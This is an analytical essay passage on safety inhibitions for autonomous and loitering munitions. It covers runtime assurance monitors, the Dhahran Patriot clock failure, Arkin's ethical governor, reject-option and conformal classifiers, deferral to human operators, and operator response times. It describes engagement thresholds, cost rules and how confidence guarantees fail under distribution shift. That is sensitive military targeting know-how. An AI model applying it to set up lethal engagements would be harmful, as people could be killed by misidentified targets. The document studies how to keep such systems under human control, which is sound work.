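Some American fighters already carry such a system. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn. His F-16 fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. A ground-collision system detected that the aircraft was about to crash, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The complex component in this case was the pilot, and the system had to detect only that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, not why he had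 stopped flying it.

The version that switches between two controllers is called Simplex. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper and quote a later summary of the idea, using "simplicity to control complexity". *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule in a form that a short program can carry out. Let u_des be the command that the complex controller wants to give and u_b the backup command. The monitor predicts the state of the machine one time step ahead if it applies u_des. The command it actually sends, u_act, is:

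- u_des, if the predicted state lies in the safe set C_S;
- u_b, in every other case.

The safe set contains only states from which the backup can still keep the machine from breaking a rule, so it is smaller than the set of states that break no rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not broken a rule because it has not hit anything, but braking cannot prevent the crash. For a munition that must stay clear of a town, the safe set excludes places from which it could no longer turn away in time.

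The backup therefore determines how much freedom the complex controller gets. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) note that a narrow certified region for the backup forces an early switch. They give mobile robots several backups to choose from during operation. A munition that can only fly home as its fallback would have to abandon its task earlier than one that can also come down on nearby open ground.

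F3269 turns this pattern into requirements for aircraft. ASTM first published it in 2017 and lists the 2021 edition as active. Designers set outer bounds that the aircraft must never cross, and a trigger threshold inside them. If the aircraft passes the threshold, a recovery function takes over, and if it passes the outer bounds, the assurance system has failed. The system's coverage is the set of conditions in which a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can also keep the aircraft safe, and designers must ensure that the system operates only there.

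For weapons, this definition of coverage exposes gaps that are easy to overlook. In the last two seconds of a dive, a munition may have a reliable monitor but no recovery maneuver that could avoid every building. In fog, it may have a good recovery, circling at a safe height, but no monitor that can detect the fog. Both conditions are outside the coverage. F3269 also warns designers against using runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function.

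The published applications mostly set limits on physical quantities. Nagarajan and colleagues list flight length, altitude, speed and area as limits that the scheme can enforce. They describe a German cargo drone whose monitor ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, to keep it from flying over populated ground. Weapon designers can use this kind of monitor almost unchanged, but they must also decide what to do with the warhead.

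Runtime assurance can limit where, when and for how long a learned recogniser may lead to an attack, but it cannot catch a wrong label within those limits. The ground-collision system can predict an impact from height, speed and terrain, but no equally simple calculation shows whether the object in a munition's camera is a tank or a tractor. If one existed, the designers would have used it instead of the neural network.

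### A missing limit at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base did not engage it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report from Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO), traced the failure to the battery's clock.

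The Patriot's computer counted time as a whole number of tenths of a second. To predict where an incoming missile would be, it had to convert the count into a number with a fractional part, and its 24-bit registers could not hold the result exactly. Each tenth of a second added an error of about 0.0000001 seconds. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths, the error had reached 0.3433 seconds.

The radar used the predicted position to place its range gate, the stretch of air where it would next look for the missile. A Scud flies at around five times the speed of sound, so a timing error of a third of a second shifts the gate by hundreds of metres. GAO reported that the gate shifted by 7 metres after one hour of running, 55 metres after eight hours, 137 metres after 20 hours and 687 metres after 100. At 20 hours the gate had shifted by half its width or more, and the system could no longer track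 a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

GAO's account mentions no alarm or lockout tied to running time. The battery kept operating, without warning, in conditions where it could not do its job. Its designers had built the Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft and expected it to move often and run for only a few hours at each site, but nobody had made the system enforce that limit.

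The information needed to set a run-time limit was available two weeks before the attack on Dhahran. On 11 February the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the range gate shifted by 20% after eight hours of running. Officials corrected the software and released it on 16 February, but they did not use the data to work out how long a battery could run before it failed. On 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but gave no number because they assumed no crew would run a battery that long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

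A running-time limit would have needed no new sensor, because the system already kept a whole-number count of tenths of a second, which the conversion error did not affect. A monitor could have warned the crew at eight hours, leaving them 12 hours to choose a quiet moment to reboot before tracking failed. Rebooting took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Over 100 hours, a reboot every eight hours would have meant 12 interruptions totalling 12 to 18 minutes, and the gate would never have shifted by more than about 55 metres. The battery would then have had a chance to engage the Scud, though it might still have missed.

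How a weapon responds to reaching a limit matters as much as the limit itself. Blocking the launchers at 20 hours would have been useless, since the battery's failure was that it did not fire. An automatic reboot could have taken the radar off the air just as a missile arrived. A visible countdown that lets the crew choose when to reboot suits a defensive weapon better. It would also have let the six batteries around Dhahran stagger their reboots.

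### Torpedoes that turn back

Torpedoes have long used a simpler kind of inhibition. In October 1944 the American submarine *Tang* fired its last torpedo at a Japanese ship, but the torpedo curved back and sank the submarine. An anti-circular-run device guards against this by comparing the torpedo's heading, taken from a gyroscope, with the course on which it left the tube. If the torpedo has turned too far, the device shuts it down or keeps it from detonating.

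The device directly measures the angle it limits, needs no view of the target and has only one response. It must act before the torpedo could get back to the submarine. It works just as well in untested water, because an angle does not depend on temperature, salinity or the shape of a hull. However, a homing torpedo that misses may need to turn round to attack again, and a strict angle limit rules out some of those attacks. The device also protects only the submarine that fired, not a merchant ship straight ahead of the torpedo.

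### Arkin's governor and adaptor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to build inhibitions into the attack decision itself. His 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* describes an ethical governor that sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon. The governor checks each proposal against rules written in logic. An attack passes this check only if it breaks no prohibition and at least one rule requires it, so the default is to hold fire. The governor then estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a weapon and aim point that keep that harm acceptable. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

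After each attack, a second component, the ethical adaptor, compares the harm that the governor predicted with the harm that the robot's sensors report. It adds any excess over the prediction to a running total that Arkin calls guilt. As the total passes successive thresholds, the adaptor disables classes of weapon. The total can't fall during a mission, so those weapons stay disabled until the mission ends.

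Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated these components in simulation, and the design depends on information that a simulation can supply directly. The governor receives the target's identity and a level of certainty from elsewhere in the robot. If the recogniser labels a tractor as a tank with high confidence, the governor checks the rules for tanks and approves the attack. The adaptor has the same problem later. It can respond to civilian harm only if the sensors identify the harm as civilian, so a burnt-out tractor still recorded as a tank adds nothing to the total of civilian harm.

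## Target recognisers that can decline to decide

Arkin's governor would approve the attack on the tractor because the recogniser gave it a confident label. One remedy is selective prediction, in which the recogniser gives no label when an error is too likely, and the weapon then holds fire or refers the object to an operator. Designers must decide how likely is too likely, a question C. K. Chow studied in the 1950s for machines that recognise written characters. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes an optimum rule for rejecting a case and relates the error rate to the rejection rate. In the simplest version, every error carries the same penalty and every rejection carries a smaller fixed penalty. If the penalty for a rejection is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the machine should answer only when its best label has more than a 90% chance of being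 right.

### Three choices and their costs

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with this approach of minimising expected loss. The same reasoning works for a weapon that can hold fire, ask an operator or engage. Let p be the probability that the object in view is a valid target. Holding fire causes a loss only if the object is a valid target, so its expected loss is pM, where M is the loss from missing one. Engaging causes a loss only if the object is not a valid target, so its expected loss is (1 − p)L, where L is the loss from a wrong attack. Asking always causes a loss D, from the operator's time and the delay.

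The weapon should take the option with the lowest expected loss. Holding fire has a lower expected loss than asking when pM < D, which means p < D/M. Engaging has a lower expected loss than asking when (1 − p)L < D, which means p > 1 − D/L. With M = 5, L = 100 and D = 2, the weapon holds fire when p is below 0.4, asks when it is between 0.4 and 0.98, and engages when it is above 0.98.

| p | Cost of holding | Cost of asking | Cost of engaging | Choice with an operator | Choice without one |
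|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 2 | 80 | Hold | Hold |
| 0.70 | 3.50 | 2 | 30 | Ask | Hold |
| 0.96 | 4.80 | 2 | 4 | Ask | Engage |
| 0.99 | 4.95 | 2 | 1 | Engage | Engage |

These three values are illustrative, and there is no agreed figure for the harm of attacking a tractor with its driver inside. Only their ratios affect the thresholds, since doubling all three leaves both thresholds unchanged. D is also based on the assumption that the operator always answers correctly, and allowing for operator error would raise it.

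### When the link to the operator fails

The last column of the table shows what happens when the weapon loses its link and can no longer refer an object to a person. It now compares pM with (1 − p)L, which are equal at p = L/(L + M) = 100/105, or about 0.952, so the engagement threshold falls from 0.98 to 0.952. The weapon would therefore attack an object at 0.96 that it would have referred to a person if the link were working, and one in 25 such attacks would hit something that is not a valid target.

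Other numbers would give the same result. Asking is worthwhile for some objects only if D is less than LM/(L + M), about 4.76 here, and 1 − D/L is then always larger than L/(L + M). Under this rule, losing a useful operator therefore always lowers the weapon's threshold for attack, so it attacks the likeliest targets among the objects it would have referred. It holds fire on the rest, from 0.4 up to 0.952, so its total number of attacks may still be small.

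With the link down, the weapon can no longer defer, so the lower threshold is correct if a mistaken attack and a missed target are each as bad as before. But a mistaken attack is probably worse, because no one can call off the dive, and this raises L. Designers would have to raise L from 100 to 245 to bring the threshold back to 0.98. The loss of the link may also mean jamming, and an enemy who can jam the link may be able to interfere with the sensors too.

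A fixed limit is simpler. The designers can forbid any attack below 0.98 without an operator, regardless of the expected losses. Just below 0.98, the rule gives an expected loss of 4.9 for holding and 2 for engaging, so the limit adds only 2.9 units at most for any object. A stricter limit would forbid all attacks that a person had not already authorised, which is Scharre's fail-safe rule.

Weapons that could face this choice are already flying. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes a test in Sweden in January 2026, in which a BAE Systems drone flew over snow, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. The drone had a continuous connection and a pilot on standby, who did not intervene, so the test did not show how the drone would behave after losing the link. Ranking alone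 also gives a drone no way to decline, because one object always ranks highest, even if only tractors are in view.

### What p has to mean

The rule works only if p is calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the objects given a p of 0.95 turn out to be valid targets. A neural network's output scores add up to 1 and so look like probabilities, but they are not automatically calibrated. *On discriminative learning of prediction uncertainty* notes that the true probabilities the rule needs are usually unavailable. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* found that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and that using a separate threshold for each class did better on images of the ground from several sensors. A weapon could likewise require a higher p for the vehicle types that most resemble civilian ones.

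Calibration also depends on how common valid targets are. Suppose developers calibrate a recogniser on images in which half the objects are tanks, and it gives an object a 0.98 probability of being a tank. The evidence in that image favours "tank" by 49 to 1. In a district where only one object in 20 is a tank, the odds before seeing the image are 1 to 19, and the same image from the same sensor brings them to 49 to 19, or a probability of 0.72. The table's rule would refer an object at 0.72 to an operator, but the recogniser still outputs 0.98.

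### Coverage and selective risk

Costs such as L are so hard to state that many researchers avoid them. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of the cost of needlessly disengaging a car's autopilot, and uses two quantities that testers can measure. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. A classifier f has a companion function g, where g(x) is 1 if the model answers input x and 0 if it declines. With a loss ℓ of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, coverage is E[g], the average of g, and selective risk is E[ℓg] / E[g].

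In the usual design, g compares the model's confidence with a threshold. The simplest measure of confidence is the highest score in the network's last layer. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if more confident predictions are more often correct, also lowers selective risk. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage.

Geifman and El-Yaniv measured such a curve for ResNet-50, a common image network, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. When the network answered 96% of the test images, 24.5% of its answers were wrong. The error rate was 19.6% at 87% coverage, 9.9% at 65%, 4.7% at 49% and 1.6% at 26%. Lowering coverage by one point removed about half a point of error between 96% and 87% coverage, but only about a seventh of a point between 49% and 26%.

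Out of 1,000 images, the network answers about 650 at 65% coverage and gets 64 wrong. At 26% coverage it answers about 259 and gets four wrong. The stricter threshold avoids about 60 errors but also withholds about 331 correct answers. On a weapon, some of those withheld answers would needlessly stop it from firing.

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on the curve. Designers can cap the selective risk and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise the risk. A cap on risk suits attacks better, because a minimum coverage would commit the weapon to answering a set share of cases, however poor the images were.

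### What the guarantees cover

A low error rate on a test sample may be luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore add a margin. Their method takes a trained network and a set of labelled images, sorts the images by confidence, and searches for a threshold at which the error rate plus the margin stays under a target. If the network makes k errors on m answered images, the upper bound b on its true error rate is the solution of

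Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ

b is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would occur with a probability of only δ. The method divides δ among the thresholds it tries, so the true selective risk is no higher than b with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The figures quoted for ResNet-50 at 26% coverage used δ = 0.001 and a target of 2%. The bound holds even if the confidence scores are uncalibrated, but it may be far from the target if the scores rank images badly.

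Small samples give weak bounds on the error rate. For a single threshold chosen in advance, 342 answers without an error support a bound of 2% at that δ, while 20 support a bound of only 29%. An army with few pictures of an enemy missile launcher could therefore have a recogniser with a perfect test record and almost no guarantee about its error rate.

The method also treats all errors alike, so mistaking a tractor for a tank counts the same as mistaking a tank for a tractor. Geifman and El-Yaniv leave separate control of the two to future work. The bound is also per image, whereas a loitering munition sees the same farmyard many times. If its recogniser wrongly cleared the farmyard for attack in one image out of 1,000, and the images were independent, there would be a 45% chance of clearing it at least once in 600 images over ten minutes. Successive images are not independent, so the real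 figure would differ, but a buyer still cannot take a limit for the whole flight directly from the limit per image.

Conformal prediction instead guarantees that the model returns a set of labels containing the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Developers take 99 labelled images that the network has not trained on and score how badly the true label fits each one, for instance as 1 minus the network's confidence in that label. They store the 90th smallest score. For a new image, the model lists every label whose score is no higher than the stored value. If the new image is of the same kind as the 99, its true label's score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Conformal papers also call this rate "coverage", but it measures something else, so the term "inclusion rate" avoids confusion.

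A weapon using a conformal classifier, which returns a set of possible labels for each object, could attack only when every label in the set is a valid target, and hold fire or ask an operator when the set is "tank, tractor". The classifier guarantees how often the set includes the true label, but only on average across all objects. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that such a guarantee does not extend to subgroups. Suppose the weapon sees 100 tanks and 900 tractors. An inclusion rate of 90% allows 100 sets that lack the true label, and all 100 could be tractors labelled only "tank". If all 100 tanks are also labelled only "tank", half of the objects cleared for attack are tractors. Calibrating tractors separately at 90% could still clear up to about 90 of them for attack. Reducing that to about one would require a rate of 99.9% for tractors, which takes at least 999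 calibration images of tractors.

### Why the guarantees lapse outside validated conditions

Both guarantees assume that the cases met in use resemble those used for calibration. Geifman and El-Yaniv assume independent draws from a single distribution. Conformal methods need a slightly weaker property, exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case are equally likely to occur in any order. The calibration images come from the validated conditions, so the theorems put no limit on the error rate once the weapon has left those conditions, which is when an inhibition matters most.

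The weapon also cannot detect that it has left its validated conditions, and its developers fix its confidence threshold before launch. If the recogniser's confidence drops over snow, the weapon holds fire more often, which at worst wastes a sortie. If its confidence stays high while its accuracy falls, the weapon keeps attacking, and no one on board can supply the true labels that would reveal its errors. Safe behaviour therefore depends on confidence falling along with accuracy, which no theorem guarantees.

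*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) warns that using the standard method on data from another distribution can produce misleading sets. Tests on several kinds of image support this. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), the method met the target rate on familiar data but missed it after the images changed. It also missed the target when only the mix of labels changed, as with the tanks that were one in two in testing and one in 20 in the field. A hospital can correct for a change in the mix by using past patient records to reweight its calibration images, but a commander may have only a rough idea of the mix of vehicles in a district, and it can change within a day.

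Armies often lack pictures of enemy equipment, so they train on synthetic ones. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) tested the use of synthetic images on a system that estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation. Prediction sets calibrated on synthetic images did not contain the true answer at the promised rate when the system was given real ones. Calibrating on synthetic images that software had altered to look real restored that rate for targets of 90% or lower, but the sets were often more cautious than necessary. The remaining error depends on how far the altered images differ from real ones, and nobody can measure that without labelled real images.

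Satellite pictures are closer to what a weapon sees. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) tested a method built to handle differences between continents, using images of 62 types of land use from 249 countries and regions. The method's sets of possible labels were meant to include the correct one 90% of the time, and they did so 88.6% of the time overall. Coverage was near or above the target in Africa, the Americas and Oceania, but lower in Asia and Europe. Images from all five continents were available for calibration, so this was an easier test than using the method in a new region. The typical set held about seven labels, so a weapon that attacks only when the set is unambiguous would almost always have held fire.

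### The Air Force's missile recogniser

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports the best-known military example of confident error, described by Major General Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. In a test, an experimental program first searched for one surface-to-surface missile using a sensor with a slanted view. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that the program was right perhaps 25% of the time, although its own estimate was 90%, and called it "confidently wrong". He blamed the training data.

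Defense One's article is the earliest known report of the test. Air Force Magazine (2021) listed the article in its news digest on 13 December 2021. According to the article, Simpson spoke on a Monday. He probably made the remark at a Defense Intelligence Agency conference, where a photograph caption, DVIDS's *Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, USAF Delivers Remarks at DoDIIS21* (2021), places him on Monday 6 December.

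Later versions have changed the story. *Problemas en reconocimiento de blancos por parte de la inteligencia artificial*, from UNDEF, Argentina's defence university, gives the program's performance as 90% in good conditions and 25% in worse ones. In Simpson's account, 90% was the program's confidence when it was mostly wrong. Defense One reports only that the program performed well in perfect conditions, without giving a figure.

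The evidence is one official's spoken summary, which didn't give the number of images or describe the model. Angle, sensor and number of missiles all changed together, so we can't tell which of them caused the drop. If the sensors were radars, the angle alone could have mattered, since Rainey and colleagues note that a higher viewing angle shortens the shadows that targets cast. The size of the drop is at least plausible, because it is close to the drop Shaya's networks showed at untested angles.

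In the worked example, a weapon with a p of 0.90 would ask an operator, or hold fire if it had none. It would do so, and be safe, only because L is 20 times M. If M, the penalty for a missed target, were 20 instead of 5, the threshold for attacking without an operator would fall to 100/120, or 0.83, and the weapon would attack on labels that were wrong about three times in four.

### When declining makes the remaining answers worse

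Raising the confidence threshold to counter overconfidence can reduce accuracy for some groups of cases even as average accuracy rises, as Jones, Sagawa and colleagues showed in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). They trained standard networks on five public datasets, each with a misleading cue. In one, most waterbirds appeared against water and most land birds against land, and the networks learned the background along with the bird. They then raised the threshold and measured accuracy for each group, defined as a combination of label and cue. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On a set of celebrity portraits, accuracy for the worst group fell, because the networks were more often wrong on that group when they were more confident. On a set of sentence pairs, accuracy for the worst group rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered half the cases,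 while accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which equals the model's confidence when its answer is right and the negative of that confidence when it is wrong. At threshold τ, the model answers only when its confidence is at least τ, and its accuracy is the share of answered cases with a positive margin. They prove that if the margins are distributed symmetrically around their mean and meet a further condition, which the normal distribution satisfies, then raising the threshold steadily increases accuracy when the model is at least 50% accurate with no threshold, and steadily decreases it otherwise.

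Two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 show how a threshold can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy for an unfamiliar group. A familiar group with a mean margin of 1 has an accuracy of 84% with no threshold, 96% at a threshold of 1 and 99% at 2. For an unfamiliar group with a mean of −0.5, accuracy falls from 31% to 18% and then 9%. If the unfamiliar group makes up 5% of cases, average accuracy still rises from 81% to 97%, so a tester who looked only at the average would conclude that the threshold worked.

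A tractor seen against the wrong kind of ground could belong to such a group. Real margins are seldom exactly symmetric, so a recogniser with low accuracy in new conditions will not always get worse as it abstains more. Jones and colleagues also found that networks trained to do well on their worst group improved on every group when they abstained more. This is only a partial solution, because the training requires group labels, and developers cannot label conditions they have not thought of.

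### Tests since 2025

More recent work has measured how abstention degrades as images drift from the training data. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) compares a model with an ideal one that has the same accuracy and always declines its wrong answers first. If a network is right on 80% of images, the ideal version makes no errors until it answers more than 80% of them. Real models fell further short of this ideal as the shift grew, and became "over-confidently wrong", in tests that included distorted artificial data and cancer scans from a hospital system absent from training. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) contains the same analysis, so it is not a second confirmation, but it lists a further test on small photographs corrupted at five levels of severity.

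One result there bears directly on Chow's rule. Temperature scaling, a standard calibration method that divides a network's raw outputs by a single constant, made the confidences more accurate on average but did not close the gap, because it hardly changes how images rank by confidence. Methods that changed the ranking, such as combining several networks, did help. A weapon needs both calibrated confidences and a good ranking.

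*Know When to Abstain* (2025) uses a likelihood ratio to score whether a model should answer, comparing how typical an input is of the model's correct answers and of its wrong ones. These scores beat earlier ones on image and language tests, including tests in which the inputs changed but the possible labels did not. A better score is therefore worth having on a weapon, though the improvement has been shown only for the shifts in those tests.

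A model's confidence can also stay high when evidence is missing. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) found that the confidence of Google's Gemini model changed only modestly when it received a third of the usual video frames. A munition's recogniser might likewise report almost the same confidence after seeing a vehicle for two seconds between trees as after watching it for a minute. The paper recommends limits on the evidence itself. For a weapon, this could be a minimum number of clear frames, which a simple monitor can count.

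Most of these tests use ordinary photographs, medical scans or text. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* lists changes that a radar recogniser should cope with, including new target types, unseen imaging conditions and other sensors. Each of these would break the assumption behind the guarantees.

According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), any guarantee against arbitrary shift must either assume something about how the data changes or allow the model to decline some inputs. Some methods let the model decline single inputs, and others let it reject the whole new dataset. Both need a batch of unlabelled images from the new conditions. A missile with seconds to its target could not collect one, but a loitering munition could do so while it circles. It could then compare the batch with its calibration images and block all attacks in the area before judging any single vehicle.

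## Returning the decision to a human operator

After an inhibition, the recogniser's label no longer justifies an attack, but the munition may still have a working camera and radio. In operator designation, the munition uses both to let a person choose the target. Scharre would call this semi-autonomous operation, in which the machine stops after each task and waits for approval. Operator designation helps only if the person can judge the object better than the recogniser could and can answer in time.

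### What the operator receives and what goes back

Suppose a loitering munition has flown over snow, its monitor has inhibited an attack, and its camera shows a vehicle beside a farm. A useful request to the operator would contain a close image of the vehicle, a wider view of the farm, the map position, the time of the picture, the recogniser's label and the reason for the inhibition. The operator needs the reason to judge which information to doubt, such as the label if the background is unfamiliar or the position if the satellite signal is lost. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of Directive 3000.09 unless it has since been replaced, requires "transparent feedback on system status" and suggests showing clearly which actions fall to the operator and which to the system.

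The radio link limits how much information reaches the operator. Over a link that carries 100 kilobits a second, a one-megabyte image takes 80 seconds and a cropped image of 50 kilobytes takes four. Jamming that slows the link without cutting it therefore forces the operator to wait longer or to work from a less detailed image, which makes it harder to tell a tractor from a tank.

The operator has to judge whether the object is a valid target, whether it is inside the permitted area, and whether people nearby rule out an attack. A second drone, a report from troops or a map that marks nearby farms may help. Without such information, the operator has only the image the recogniser used. If fog hid a tank's tracks and turret from the recogniser, it probably hides them from the operator too.

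The operator's order must identify one object. If the vehicle passes behind a barn while the operator is deciding, the munition must match whatever comes out with the vehicle in the operator's picture, and it may use the doubtful recogniser to do so. A cautious design would tie the order to a track number, a position and an expiry time, and cancel it if the track breaks. Similarly, the 2023 directive counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a "specific target group" that an operator can select, but not a model of tank. An operator who authorises attacks on any tank of a certain model leaves the selection to the recogniser.

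Designers must also decide whether a weapon needs the operator's approval to attack or goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it. A veto gives weak protection when a weapon is outside its validated conditions, because the weapon can't distinguish an operator who agrees from one who is busy or whose link has failed. Bloomberg reported in June that revised US targeting doctrine, approved in April, looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

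### Learning when to defer

The three-way cost rule assigned a fixed penalty to asking an operator and assumed that the operator always answered correctly. Learning to defer drops that assumption. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel set out the approach in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), and Mozannar and Sontag developed a training method with stronger guarantees in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020).

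The system has two learned parts. For an input x, the classifier h gives a label, and the deferral function r is 1 if the case goes to the human and 0 if it does not. With y as the true label, m as the human's answer and ℓ as the loss from a wrong answer, training aims to minimise

L(h, r) = E[(1 − r(x)) · ℓ(h(x), y) + r(x) · ℓ(m, y)]

The first term counts the machine's errors on the cases it keeps, and the second counts the human's errors on the cases it passes on. If every error adds 1 to the loss, the best policy is to defer when the human is more likely than the machine to be right on that input. Madras and colleagues showed that when the human's loss is the same on every case, the problem reduces to the older one, with its fixed penalty for deferring. They also allowed for a human with information the model lacks, like the operator with a second drone.

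Because r switches abruptly between 0 and 1, a network cannot learn it directly by small adjustments. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the network's list of labels. If q(y) is the network's score for the true label and q(defer) its score for deferring, the training loss for one case is

−log q(y) − [m = y] · log q(defer)

The square bracket is 1 when the human was right and 0 otherwise. Every case pushes up the score for the true label, and cases the human got right also push up the score for deferring. Minimising this loss provably leads to the best deferral policy, given enough data and a flexible enough network.

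For a weapon, the two kinds of operator error lead to very different losses. Let a be the chance that the operator approves an object that is not a valid target, and b the chance that the operator rejects a valid one. Asking the operator has an expected loss of D + pbM + (1 − p)aL, where p, M and L are, as before, the probability of a valid target, the loss from missing one and the loss from a wrong attack. D now covers only the operator's time and the delay. With M = 5, L = 100, D = 2 and error rates invented for the example, the thresholds move as follows.

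| Operator | Hold fire if p is below | Ask if p is between | Engage if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 0.40 | 0.40 and 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Clear picture: a = 2%, b = 10% | 0.62 | 0.62 and 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Fog: a = 10%, b = 30% | 0.89 | 0.89 and 0.96 | 0.96 |

The range in which asking is worthwhile shrinks as the operator becomes less reliable. The weapon should now hold fire on most of the objects that drop out of this range. At the top of the range, however, the rule also lets the weapon attack without approval at a slightly lower threshold, as it did when the link failed, so the fixed limit on unapproved attacks is needed here too.

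Developers normally measure a and b, or train r, on pictures that operators judged in normal conditions. For an object seen through fog with a p of 0.70, a weapon that still uses the clear-weather rates calculates a loss of 2.95 from asking the operator and 3.50 from holding fire, so it asks. But the operator approves one wrong target in ten in fog, and the real loss from asking is 6.05, so holding fire would have been better. The value of p may also be wrong in fog.

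Operators need to be tested on pictures degraded by fog, heavy compression and missing frames, with separate error rates stored for each condition. Where nobody has measured the operators, there is no basis for assuming that they will decide better than the weapon. Mozannar and Sontag's image tests included simulated experts who were perfect on some categories and guessed on the rest. Such experts are useful for checking the method, but they do not simulate fatigue or the effect of weather on what an operator can see.

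Later research has dealt with some of the other gaps. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro's *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (2025) adds a constraint that controls how work is shared between the model and its human experts. Because the constraint governs the overall division of cases, it would not stop several munitions from sending requests in the same second. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues' *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) shows that small, deliberate changes to inputs can send cases to the wrong expert or overload one of them, and proposes a training method that resists this. An enemy might get a similar effect with cheap decoys just ambiguous enough for the weapon to refer them to its operator.

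### A budget of thirty seconds

A munition flying at 50 metres a second towards an object 1,500 metres away will reach it in 30 seconds. If the request and reply together take 1 second on the link, the operator needs 15 seconds to judge the picture, and the munition cannot break off in its last 4 seconds, there are 10 seconds to spare.

A second munition that sends its request at the same moment has to wait for the first. The operator finishes with the first after 15 seconds and with the second after 30, so the second answer arrives at 31 seconds, past the 26-second deadline. One operator who handles n simultaneous requests in turn needs 15n + 5 seconds, which sets a minimum distance for each number of requests.

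| Simultaneous requests | Time needed | Minimum distance at 50 metres a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 seconds | 1,000 metres |
| 2 | 35 seconds | 1,750 metres |
| 3 | 50 seconds | 2,500 metres |
| 10 | 155 seconds | 7,750 metres |

Requests are likely to arrive together, because snow, fog or jamming affects every munition in the area at about the same time. If ten munitions 1,500 metres from their objects all refer the decision to one operator, only one gets an answer. A test with one munition and one attentive operator would not reveal this problem.

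If the monitor trips too late, the operator cannot answer even a single request in time. A munition that is 900 metres from its target when the inhibition starts has 18 seconds left, and only 13 of them are available for a judgement that takes 15. In this example, the weapon needs a different fallback below 1,000 metres. A munition that can circle gives the operator more time, but it uses more fuel and is exposed for longer.

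The 15 seconds is only a typical value. The operator of a lone munition at 1,500 metres has 25 seconds, and if one judgement in six takes longer, one request in six expires. Designers may be tempted to shorten the judgement to fit in more requests. Experiments with drivers show the effects of hurrying.

### How quickly drivers take back control

Researchers have studied takeover from automated driving mostly in simulators, where they can repeat the same emergency safely. In "Take over!" (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013), a simulated car drove itself while the driver worked on another task. The car then asked the driver to take over either 5 or 7 seconds before it would hit an obstacle blocking the lane. Drivers with 5 seconds decided faster but generally handled the situation worse.

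Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017) measured how long drivers took to resume control when there was no emergency. Twenty-six people sat in a simulated car that drove itself at 70 miles an hour, and took over when it prompted them. The median time was about 4.5 seconds when they had nothing else to do and about 6 seconds when they had been reading. In both conditions, the slowest took more than 20 seconds.

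Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) compared average takeover times from 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. People responded faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when they had been holding a device or looking at another task. Times also varied more between individuals when the average was longer, so the average alone is a poor guide to how long the slowest operators take.

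Most of these times end at the driver's first action, but regaining competent control takes longer. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off. This is longer than the munition's whole flight.

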